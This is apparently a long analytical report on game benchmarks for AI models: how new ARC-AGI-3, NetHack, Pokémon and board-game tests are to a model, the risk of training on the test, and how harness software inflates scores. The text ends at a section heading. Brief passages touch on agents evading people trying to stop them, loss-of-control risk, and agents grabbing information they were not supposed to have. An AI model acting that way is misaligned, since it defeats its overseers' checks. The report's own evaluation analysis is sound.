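The best-known long games are poor tests of how models handle unfamiliar games. *BALROG* (2024) is a suite of six game environments for language models, ranging from simple navigation to NetHack. GPT-4o had the highest overall score in the first results, at 32%, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests scoring low across the board*.

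A NetHack game can take tens of thousands of actions, and a player has to descend more than 50 levels to win. *BALROG* takes the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level an agent reaches, and scores it by the share of human players at the same point who went on to win, so a score of 20% doesn't mean the agent finished a fifth of the game. The score may also overstate how well an agent is doing if it rushes downstairs and arrives with a weaker character than the people who got that far.

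The best episode on the public leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, scored 20.61%. Fox and colleagues' best first episode, with GPT-5.6, reached 25.7%, and their best result within five episodes was 40.8%. These are the luckiest runs, and average scores are lower. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each seed, so a model can't have memorised the map. But Fox and colleagues think models probably know the game's conventions, such as what its monsters and items do. The game is therefore a better test of long-range planning and survival than of learning an unknown game.

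Crafter, another game in the suite, is a simplified relative of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights. *AutoMem* (2026) describes it as having 17 actions, 22 achievements and episodes of up to about 1,000 steps. The score is the share of achievements unlocked. GPT-4o reached 33% in 2024, which is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Crafter's worlds vary, but anyone who knows Minecraft can guess that a pickaxe requires wood, and language models have been trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft.

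Pokémon is the most familiar of these games. Ashok and colleagues found that leading models could recall almost every step needed to progress through Pokémon Red. GPT-5, for example, knew that the guards blocking the way into one city would let the player through in exchange for a drink from a rooftop vending machine at another city's department store, which a new player would have to discover. Several AI companies have shown their models completing Pokémon games, but Ashok and colleagues attribute this partly to harnesses that read information directly from the game's memory, including which tiles the character can walk on.

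Models that play without such help are slow. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measured how quickly they could win the first of eight badges in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time, compared with about 11 minutes for the human record. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. Kimi K3 stalled before winning the badge. The human record is a demanding comparison, but the models' training data covered this game at length.

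### How much of this ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-3's games, by contrast, are new to the player but short. People had about 20 minutes for each. Fox and colleagues' agents finished the public games sb26 and cd82 in a median of 157 and 213 actions, respectively, across all levels. Harder games take more actions. When the researchers raised the limit from 500 to 2,000 actions per game, Claude Fable 5's score on the public set, counting the better of two runs, rose from 82.1% to 97.4%. By comparison, a single episode of NetHack can exceed 10,000 actions.

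Errors also do less harm in ARC-AGI-3 than in most long tasks. Because the games are deterministic, a 50-move plan based on the correct rules will work every time. An agent that makes a mistake can restart the level, which only lowers its efficiency, so an agent that makes many mistakes can still finish every game if it repairs them all. Being able to repair mistakes is useful, but it would not protect an agent whose mistakes were permanent or visible to the people trying to stop it.

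Some of the games require credit assignment. In g50t, the player can "rewind" to create a ghost that repeats its earlier path, and must arrange for the ghost to stand on a switch at the right moment. The current board doesn't show the path the ghost will follow, so Ashok and colleagues overstate when they describe the games as fully observable. In sb26 and cd82, by contrast, the board shows most of what the player needs, and agents did well with or without a log.

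Even in g50t, an action's consequence comes some moves later in the same level, and finishing a level immediately confirms that the player has done something right. Mostly just the rules carry over between levels, and later levels combine them in new ways. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore good evidence that a model can combine newly learned rules into plans of perhaps 50 moves, but weak evidence that it could trace a failure to a decision it made last week.

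### Games that are both unseen and long

Few tests combine unfamiliar rules with long play, probably because they take a lot of work to make: people have to write a long game, and others must play it for many hours to provide a baseline. If a long game becomes popular, players write guides to it, and the guides end up in models' training data.

One solution is to use games that few people have written about. Ashok and colleagues chose Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism, two fan-made games with new regions and mechanics. Leading models got less than 30% of the steps right when quizzed on how to progress through them. The researchers then had Gemini 3.6 Flash play with a harness that kept a map, a memory and a hierarchy of goals. In Pokémon Red, it got its first Pokémon, beat a rival and reached the next city within 100 steps. In Pokémon Brown, it wandered around the starting town and never got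 a Pokémon, because the professor who hands them out lives in the next town.

The contrast shows how much familiarity helps, but the test covered only one model and 100 steps of a game that takes thousands. The failures also had little to do with long-range planning. In Pokémon Brown, the agent didn't explore far enough. In Pokémon Red, it eventually got stuck because it forgot it had already chosen a Pokémon and kept trying to choose another.

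An individual developer had more success with a game nobody else had seen. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, a post from August 2026, describes a game in which the player has to find three keys and carry them all to one room to open three locks. Opus 5 was the first model to finish it, but the developer had spent four months refining the harness on this one game and had added a map, a causal diagram and a step that made the agent state its hypotheses.

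*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is the most informative test of this kind. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. A model plays the first five days of the game ten times, taking notes as it goes, and its score is the better of its last two playthroughs. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model receives the rulebook but has to find the 21 scoring objectives itself.

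Players who assign credit badly do worse in this game. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of cards, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. A poor choice can therefore hold the player back for hours without any single move looking wrong. Damage, called fatigue in the game, removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so careless play leaves the player with fewer turns.

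Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that models were bad at both planning and credit assignment. The models tried few kinds of deck. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play, so they got about eight rounds a day instead of 15. Their scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs.

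That changed within months. After GPT-6 Astra's release in September, Epoch AI began to see average scores above the human median and occasional scores that matched the best human players. Part of the increase came from a card that let players avoid much of the fatigue and travel. The top human player had exploited the card too, but Epoch AI banned it to measure broader learning.

By October, models were also learning from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. At the time of an audit in July, such gains were either indistinguishable from zero or negative. The human comparison rests on only 13 people, whom the organisers recruited through their own networks, and a full campaign is four or five times as long as the part Epoch AI uses. Still, ten playthroughs would take a human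 20 to 40 hours, far longer than any game in ARC-AGI-3. Scores on both the short games and the long one rose sharply with Astra, although we would expect a generally stronger model to do better at both.

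## Whether the games are new to the model

Epoch AI chose an obscure board game for its test and Ashok and colleagues chose fan-made Pokémon games because a model that has read about a game can play it partly from memory. If an agent playing the five-square game for the first time goes straight to the blue square and then through the door, it has either been lucky or seen a similar game before. Its win is no evidence that it could cope with a situation nobody had prepared it for, but the generality view depends on high scores being evidence of that ability.

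Familiarity with a game is a reason to discount a model's high scores but not its low ones, since failing at a game it has practised is, if anything, better evidence of a weakness. Whether the games were new to the model therefore became a more pressing question in the second half of 2026, as ARC-AGI-3 scores climbed.

### New levels from one generator

A procedural generator builds game levels by making random choices within set limits. Its seed fixes those choices, so the same seed always produces the same level. Researchers can train an agent on levels from some seeds and test it on levels from others.

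A generator for the five-square game might put the door at the right-hand end of a row of 5 to 20 squares, and the agent and the blue square on any two of the others, which makes 2,272 different levels. If an agent practises on 100 of them and is tested on the rest, it can't rely on memorised lists of moves to win. But new levels don't necessarily have new rules. "Go to the blue square, then to the door" wins all 2,272 levels, so an agent that learned this in practice can win the test levels without discovering anything new.

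In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games in which a generator chooses the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on the full range of levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close that gap.

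In a second experiment, the agents always practised the same levels in the same order, much as in the Atari games that researchers commonly used at the time. They became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When Cobbe and colleagues then chose the levels at random, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing that carried over.

Those agents started with no knowledge, so the figure of 10,000 doesn't apply to today's language models, which may need only a few examples to learn a rule. Even an agent that did as well in the test as in practice had only learned to play new levels of a familiar game. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers created four more games and held them back for the evaluation, so that entrants could not tune their methods to them.

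### Generating the games as well

DeepMind built a generator that varies the goals too. In its 3D playground, XLand, a goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent, with "and", "or" and "not". Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that this allows more than 10^37 different two-player games. After training on about 700,000 games, their final agent scored in 95% of the test tasks, and the rest were impossible even for people. The standard for scoring was low, because the agent only had to satisfy the goal for at least one moment in a two-minute episode. But it also coped with some hand-made games it had never practised, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

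Stooke and colleagues also measured novelty. They defined the distance between two goals as the share of possible situations in which one goal earns a reward and the other doesn't. Suppose the only things that matter are whether the player holds a sphere and whether the sphere is near a cube, which makes four possible situations. "Hold the sphere" earns a reward in two of them and "hold the sphere near the cube" in one of those two, so the goals differ in one situation out of four and their distance is 0.25. The researchers used such distances to keep the tasks that guided training away from those in the final test. But "hold the sphere" and "don't hold the sphere" are as far apart as two goals can be, even though a player who understands one understands the other. A large distance between two games therefore doesn't guarantee that the second will feel new to someone who knows the first.

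Every XLand task also has the same controls, the same physics and the same few objects, in four shapes and three colours. A later version, described in DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), made the games less predictable by hiding some of the rules. For example, two objects that came close together might vanish and leave a third, and an agent called AdA had to discover such rules by trial and error. AdA kept its memory from one attempt at a task to the next. On 30 hand-made tasks, its scores rose over repeated attempts about as fast as people's did.

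But AdA failed at a few tasks that people could solve. In one, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. This single task is weak evidence that AdA had learned to experiment mainly in ways that earned reward in its generated training tasks. The generator had 10^40 possible tasks, but even one that large can still leave out most of the ideas a person would think of.

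### Games from language models and from shops

Language models can now both write and play games. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o1 to write rulebooks and code for 1,000 two-player games, at a cost of $1,162. The researchers discarded games that crashed, never ended or gave a skilled player no clear advantage, which left 126. Against specially trained opponents, models that answer without reasoning first won 7–9% of matches, and reasoning models won 31–36%. If the games ever end up in training data, the researchers can generate new ones.

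A game that a language model writes may not be new to a language model, though. Verma and colleagues used a plagiarism detector to compare the games' code with one another. The typical game had a similarity of 0.41 to its closest match, compared with 0.72 for a collection of plagiarised programs. They did not use it to compare the games with ones that people already play. In one of the paper's examples, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, and a player who can't move loses. Mathematicians have long known an equivalent game, Dawson's chess, which dates from the 1930s. The filtering also made the collection less varied. Number games grew from 20% of it to 37%, probably because they are the easiest to program correctly.

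*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rebuild 100 popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam, with human testers suggesting corrections. A new game takes about half an hour to make, testers can add unfamiliar mechanics to create variants, and the researchers keep 90% of the games private. The best of seven models from 2025 reached only 8.5% of the median human score. The games had new code but mostly familiar rules. People rated their mechanics 86 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 17 for unrelated games. So the low scores can't be mainly due to unfamiliar rules, and even a test that keeps all its games secret may measure something other than the ability to cope with novelty.

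Another method is to hold back whole commercial games. Google DeepMind trained SIMA 2, an agent based on its Gemini model, to play 3D games with a keyboard and mouse, using recordings of people playing games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports the agent's results on two games left out of this training. In Minecraft, it completed 26 of 50 kinds of task. In ASKA, a Viking survival game from 2024, it completed a variety of tasks that its predecessor could not. People who had played other video games, but neither of these, succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. The researchers caution against comparing these figures directly with the agent's, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

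Minecraft and ASKA were new to SIMA 2 to different degrees. Gemini's training included a great deal of text about Minecraft, and the researchers wanted to see how much that would help. It probably included less about ASKA, but players of ASKA gather materials, craft tools, build and fight, just as they do in the games SIMA 2 trained on. Training on text about games was not enough by itself, since two Gemini models without SIMA 2's extra training succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the training games.

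The researchers also tried SIMA 2 in stranger settings: The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unusual suction tool, and photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, created on the spot. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk with a person telling it what to do, and it could find its way to landmarks in the Genie worlds. The researchers reported no success rates for either setting.

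A held-out game also stops being new once the agent practises it. SIMA 2 trained on its own attempts at a fixed set of ASKA tasks, scored by Gemini, and its scores rose until they passed the success threshold across the whole set. *Learn2Play Bench* uses rules that contradict common sense, which makes prior knowledge misleading, but these rules would also lose their effect on a model that had trained on enough such games.

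### How ARC Prize tried to keep its games new

ARC Prize had people design its games and required each one to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test for whether two games in the collection are too alike. It compares a program that solves both games with two separate programs that each solve one. If the joint program is at least 50% shorter than the other two combined, the games are probably too alike, because the joint program needs only one copy of whatever the two solutions share.

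The threshold is more lenient than it sounds. If each solution takes 200 lines and the two have 150 lines in common, the joint program takes 150 + 50 + 50 = 250 lines. That is 37.5% shorter than 400, so the games pass, although they share three quarters of their code. More generally, let L be the length of the shortest program that does a job. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for either:

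L(A and B) ≥ max[L(A), L(B)] ≥ [L(A) + L(B)] / 2

The saving can therefore be at most 50%, which requires a single program, no longer than either of the two, that solves both games. Programs in practice are rarely as short as they could be, so the test may catch a few other pairs too. But it is a test for near-duplicates, and closely related games can pass it. It also can't detect a game that resembles something in a model's training data, because it only compares ARC Prize's games with each other.

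The other precaution was to give ARC-AGI-3's private games few mechanics in common with its public ones. In the two earlier tests, the public and private puzzles were much alike, so practising on the public ones was good preparation for the private ones. ARC Prize also made most of the games in ARC-AGI-3 private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one.

This makes it much harder to prepare by studying the public set. But all 135 games come from one studio and share the same board, palette, controls, permitted concepts and tutorial structure. A studio with firm design rules is in some ways a generator too, and a model could learn its habits.

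### What Gemini 3 already knew

ARC Prize had a specific reason to worry that models had been prepared for its tests. In late 2025 it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, presenting the puzzles as grids of digits. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC Prize uses those colours for 3 and 6 when it shows the puzzles to people, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. Randomly assigning the ten correct colours to the ten digits would match both 3 and 6 only one time in 90.

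So Gemini 3 had almost certainly learned from ARC material, though it may not have seen the private puzzles. The public puzzles use the same colour code, and ARC Prize released them partly so that developers could train on them. Chollet and colleagues think the familiarity helped, but could not tell how much or whether it was deliberate.

A few months later, *ARC-AGI-3* explained how a developer could defeat a private test without seeing it. The developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles like the public ones, keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check, trains the model on the reasoning that led to them, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, almost any private puzzle will resemble some that the model has practised. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two tests, "either incidentally or intentionally". The colour code is weak evidence for this, because a model could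 have picked it up from far less exposure.

### Could developers do the same with games?

Training a model on similar games would take more work, but nothing obvious prevents it. Language models can write playable games cheaply, as Verma's and Ying's teams showed, and each game's program registers when the player has won, so success can be checked automatically. ARC Prize calls the result "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to keep it out of the official results, but running a model on a company's servers doesn't reveal what the company trained it on.

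The 2026 scores partly fit this suspicion. Some models, such as Inkling 2 Small, did very well on the static puzzles and very badly on the games. Developers may have prepared those models for the old format and not yet for the new one, or small models may simply perform poorly in long interactions.

Other results suggest that preparation can't be the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra also outscored GPT-5.6 Sol in *Learn2Play Bench*, and scores on Earthborne Rangers rose sharply after Astra's release. The *Learn2Play Bench* text game about a fussy king and Earthborne Rangers, a board game about a wilderness, have little in common with ARC-AGI-3's grids of coloured cells, so training on imitations of ARC-AGI-3 would probably not have helped much with either.

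The high-scoring competition entry that Frieder describes is harder to interpret. The agent did well without training on the test games, although one version switched to weights from additional reinforcement learning after six hours. But its designers knew the format, and the open model they started from may already have been trained on similar games.

### When preparation becomes skill

Defenders of the games can also accept the charge but dispute its importance. Training on a very wide variety of games may be how a model acquires a general ability to learn new ones. An agent can memorise 100 practice levels but not billions of different tasks, so with that many tasks, learning how to work out the rules becomes the better strategy.

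AdA provides the best evidence for this. Otherwise identical agents were trained on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks, then tested on tasks in neither pool. The agents with the larger pool scored higher, especially on the tasks where agents had been doing worst, so they must have learned something more general than the answers to the additional tasks. But most of the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and the tool task shows that the skill had limits. Broad training produced real adaptability, though it may not have extended far beyond the kind of task used in training.

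The risk of losing control of a model depends less on how the model acquired a skill than on how widely the skill applies. A model that could find its way around any unfamiliar computer system would be just as dangerous if its developer had trained it on a billion puzzle games. A perfect score on puzzle games would not be alarming if the model's skill extended only to those games.

Testers could measure how narrow a model's skill is by using games less and less like those in ARC-AGI-3. They might start with new games from the same studio, then use games by other designers with different boards and controls, then text games with hidden rules, and finally unfamiliar software without a manual. Suppose two models both score 80% on the first set. If one scores 75%, 70% and 65% on the others and the second scores 50%, 20% and 5%, the second model's skill is much narrower. The testers would need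 human scores on every set to check that the later ones weren't simply harder. They would also have to order the sets by judgement, since even XLand's precise measure of distance didn't capture what is new to a player.

A more direct test would be to train one copy of an open model on many imitation ARC-AGI-3 games and another copy on the same amount of unrelated material, then give both copies all four sets. If the first copy did better only on ARC-like games, the training would have merely prepared it for that kind of game, but if it also did better with the unfamiliar software, the defenders would be right. Repeating the experiment with larger and more varied collections of games would show whether broader training improves performance on a wider range of tasks.

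An easier test requires no knowledge of the training data. Designers could make pairs of games that look identical but differ in one hidden rule, which follows the usual pattern in one version and breaks it in the other. An agent that relied on resemblance to familiar games would do well in the first version and waste moves in the second, while a good explorer's performance would drop much less. People should play both versions for comparison, since they also expect games to follow familiar patterns.

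Scores for individual games can also reveal narrow preparation, which tends to help a great deal in some games and not at all in others. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. The model itself was unchanged, because all the preparation had gone into the harness.

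## How much of a score belongs to the software around the model

The harness that took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game was an early sign of how much the software around a model can change its score. GPT-5.6 Sol has since played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in at least four harnesses, each time at maximum reasoning effort:

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
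| OpenAI's version, which keeps reasoning and summarises old messages | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming | 62.3% |
| Schema, in which the model writes the game's rules as a program | 96.7% |

The top two rows come from OpenAI and the other two from *Schema*. Nobody retrained the model between them.

The 96.7% can't be divided into a share for the model and a share for the software. Claude Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games by 13.3 points in Anthropic's own coding harness and by 13.1 points in Schema. Moving either model from the coding harness to Schema added about 40 points, so the choice of harness mattered about three times as much as the choice between these two models. But software helps only if it supplies what the model was missing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of just 5.2% on the public games for OpenClaw, a harness with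 memory and tools for running code.

### Between two moves

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the most popular definition of an agent, which is a model plus a harness. The model reads its input and produces text. The harness does nearly everything else that happens between two moves:

1. It takes the new board from the game and converts it into something the model can read, such as 4,096 colour codes.
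2. It puts together a request from the instructions, the board, and whatever it has kept of earlier moves and notes. This material is the model's context, and the model can see nothing else.
3. It sends the request. The model reasons, often in text that the user never sees, and replies with a move or asks for a tool.
4. If the model has asked for a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues.
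5. It passes the move to the game and stores what it will keep for the next request.

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, adds that a harness determines what the model may do without asking, recovers from failures and shows a person what happened. The program that gives an agent its memory therefore often also enforces the agent's permissions.

Most of the differences in scores come from what the harness keeps between requests. In the five-square game, a model that has just found the door shut might reason that the blue square could be a switch, and start walking left. If the harness discards that reasoning, the next request shows that the agent went right and then left, but not why. The model then has to interpret the game again from the beginning, and it may form a different theory and turn round before it reaches the blue square.

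According to OpenAI, after every action in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also began deleting the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 boards. Fox and colleagues' agents needed about 157 actions for one of the quicker public games. In a game of that length, the official harness would have deleted the tutorial well before the end, and the model would have kept the lessons only if it had kept copying them forward in its notes.

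OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, retained reasoning and compaction (its name for summarising old messages). Together they nearly tripled the model's score and cut the text it generated to about a sixth, because the model no longer had to work out the game again every turn. OpenAI published no separate score for each setting, so their individual effects are unknown.

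The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. The comparison favors Sol, which scored lower on the semi-private games (7.8%) than on the public ones (13.3%) in the official harness. A fairer comparison is with the average human tester, who scored 48% on the public games by OpenAI's estimate from ARC Prize's gameplay logs.

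### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both its standard harness and the provider adapter, at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives each run's score and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
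| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The much-quoted gap between 62.7% and 99.9% compares the best run in each harness. When both harnesses use the same reasoning effort, the gap is 80 points at low effort and 36 at maximum. It narrows because Astra did far better in the standard harness when it reasoned more before each move, while effort made almost no difference with the adapter. This is presumably because a model that keeps its earlier conclusions has less to work out before each move.

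The bottom row is the most surprising, with a gain of more than 60 points. If Astra produced no hidden reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to preserve, and better handling of long histories would have to explain nearly all of the gain.

The adapter was also cheaper at every level. Across both sets of games, its runs were about 3.7 times faster overall, and it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort. A company using Astra for real work would have no obvious reason to choose the standard harness.

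The gaps between scores with an adapter and scores in the standard harness remained in the results that ARC Prize released in December. The scores that Faisal reported differ by about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, 48 for Gemini 4 Argon and 17 for Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini and Fable score almost the same with their adapters but 31 points apart in the standard harness. Part of that difference may come from skill at deciding what to write down, because a model in the standard harness can carry forward only its notes. But the two models may also differ in how well they learn games, and adapter scores so close to 100% could hide that.

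In the standard harness, testers can read the notes that a model carries from move to move. The adapter gave Astra better memory, but Astra also carried forward reasoning that ARC Prize could not see.

### Writing the rules as a program

Schema stores what a model has learned in a stricter form than notes. The model writes its theory of the game as a program, and the harness supplies tools for checking and using it. *Schema* describes four operations, which would work like this in the five-square game:

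1. Hypothesise. The model writes a program that predicts the result of any move. In its first version, the player wins on reaching the door.
2. Certify. The harness replays all the recorded moves through the program and lists the wrong predictions. The program predicts a win on the second move, but the record shows a shut door. The model adds a rule that the door opens only after a visit to the blue square, and now every prediction is right.
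3. Plan. The harness searches inside the program for moves that reach a target, without using up any moves in the real game. It finds two steps left and four right.
4. Act. The harness makes the moves one at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch it cancels the rest of the plan and hands the surprise back to the model.

In symbols, let o₁, o₂, … be the observations and a₁, a₂, … the actions. For a program P and a history H, the set of mismatches is

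M(P, H) = { i : P's prediction after action aᵢ disagrees with oᵢ₊₁ }

and the program passes if M is empty. Passing doesn't make it correct. A program in which the door opens by itself after five moves would fit the same record. The model can deal with this by choosing an experiment as the target of its search, such as reaching the door on the sixth move without having touched the blue square.

Opus 4.8, Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol played the 25 public games at two effort settings. Their scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2% in the official harness and from 86.1% to 99.2% in Schema. Fable 5, which had the highest score, used 57% as many actions as the human baseline across all 183 levels.

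A slightly different figure, 98.98%, had appeared on the project's website in July. Zeng and colleagues obtained it by running Opus 4.8 on every game, rerunning any game that scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5, and keeping the higher score. The same rule with two effort levels of GPT-5.6 Sol gave 95.35%. Keeping the better of two attempts can only raise a total, and it requires knowing which games went badly, but in a real task nobody may know that. Schema doesn't need this rule to score well, though, since the later paper lists 99.2% for Fable 5 alone.

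The researchers also tested Schema with parts removed, using Opus 4.8 on the ten longest public games. The full system scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with prose lowered the score to 58.8%, removing the search tools lowered it to 59.2%, and removing the check against the record lowered it to 62.3%. Letting plans continue after a wrong prediction lowered the score most, to 52.4%. In one level of ls20, for example, the agent assumed it could reuse refuelling stations. It made 42 more moves after the first sign that something was wrong, and ran out of energy.

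Schema's designers could study the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so it matters that the method also worked on *DiG-bench*, a set of text games with hidden rules. With Schema, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at medium effort, 20 at high effort and all 21 at maximum effort. In the basic harness it won 11, 16 and 19. The narrowing gap suggests that Astra can make up for some of what Schema provides by thinking longer. But the gap was also bound to shrink as the basic harness scores rose, because Astra with Schema had only two games left to gain after medium effort.

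With a powerful harness, a high score may come from leaked information instead of from play, so researchers need to check for leaks. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) used a similar method in May, with an agent that had broad access to the computer it ran on. Its researchers had to look for ways the agent might obtain information it was not supposed to have, and they describe earlier versions of their harness that were vulnerable.

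### A kernel optimiser and a single graphics card

NVIDIA's AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) was built for a different job, which makes its result more interesting than another high score from a specialised system. One agent with a lasting memory repeatedly inspects its work, plans, makes changes and tests them, while a supervisor watches for stalled progress and can intervene. NVIDIA (2026) first used AVO to speed up GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. It explored more than 500 directions and produced code up to 10.5% faster than a leading alternative.

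NVIDIA then connected the same agent to ARC-AGI-3, changing only the tools and the evaluation. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, it completed all 183 public levels and scored 100%. The company describes this as a rise from a 30% baseline, but that figure matches Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games, so the comparison probably mixes public and semi-private results. Even so, a harness made for long engineering work suited the games, which is some evidence that the two need similar support.

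PRO-LONG, Fox and colleagues' searchable log, is much simpler. According to Strands Agents, an agent-building toolkit that adopted the idea, Fox's team found that the log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness with similar scores.

The offline systems in ARC Prize's 2026 contest used openly available models and played games that the systems' developers could not see. ARC Prize described the three leading entries at the end of June. The leader, from Tufa Labs, used a 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing and running Python. The team found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it was left to improvise. They credited their progress to better base models and to showing the model images of the board. The third-placed entry could generate several candidate moves and choose among them, but its best run had all of that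 switched off.

These findings are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's emphasis on system design. Elaborate tools that larger models can use may hinder small ones, or developers who can see the games may build tools that suit only those games. The maker of the third-placed entry noted that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the contest leaderboard, which is a good reason to expect Schema and AVO to score somewhat lower on hidden games.

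Tufa Labs later won the contest with 72.56%. Frieder's system, which also did well on the public leaderboard, used a model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on one graphics card. Frieder attributed the result to many complementary choices, none decisive on its own. Anyone can download such a model and keep improving the software around it, and the model's developer can't withdraw the copies.

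### Full records and summaries

If memory matters so much, its form should matter too. *Learn2Play Bench* compared several ways of carrying experience from one episode of a text game to the next. One put the complete record of earlier episodes into the model's context. Others had a model condense the record into lessons, workflows or revised instructions.

With Kimi K3, the complete record gave the best or joint-best result on all four measures. The learning gain was 16.9 points, against 14.8 for the next best method, which wrote down lessons after each episode. The researchers' explanation is that an agent with the complete record can go back to the evidence, while a summary can turn a guess into a rule, as in the GemForge run whose instructions ruled out untested combinations.

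With Claude Opus 5, however, revised instructions gave a higher peak score than the full record (66.1 against 60.9), and two of the other methods gave slightly larger learning gains. This may be because a stronger model writes better summaries. Full records also cost more to process as they grow, and a model can overlook things in them, so PRO-LONG keeps the record outside the context and has the model search it.

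*Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether memory from one game helps in a different game. Kimi K3.1 Pro played a series of ARC-AGI-3 tasks in a harness that kept its memory, and again in the same harness with its memory wiped. Keeping the memory produced no measurable savings. So far, the large gains have come from remembering the game in progress.

*Learn2Play Bench* also held the model fixed and changed the whole harness. Opus 5's peak score was 74.5 in the open-source harness OpenCode and 81.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in OpenAI's Codex, which would have moved it from eighth to fourth among the eleven models tested in OpenCode. The researchers think this is because companies train their models in their own harnesses and adapt those harnesses to their models. Testing every model in the same harness may therefore disadvantage some more than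 others.

### A common interface or the usual one

The dispute between OpenAI and ARC Prize centres on how much of a score belongs to the software around the model. ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company. The harness provides all the information a player needs, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. If each company used its own software, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model.

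OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation. It argues that using a harness that discards reasoning is also a choice, and doesn't match how people use the model in ChatGPT or Codex. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models using tests with the same settings as its products.

François Chollet of ARC Prize told The Decoder that he rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but found this acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost. This rule allows retained reasoning and compaction. Schema is harder to classify because its method is general but its makers developed and tested it on these games.

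ARC Prize now sensibly publishes both conditions with labels, but people often leave out the labels when they quote the scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, opens with the statement that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and doesn't mention the adapter there.

The two sides mostly answer different questions. The standard harness holds the software constant, so it suits comparing models and tracking them over time, even if it isn't perfectly neutral. The adapter comes closer to showing what a customer's agent can do.

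### What a low score can rule out

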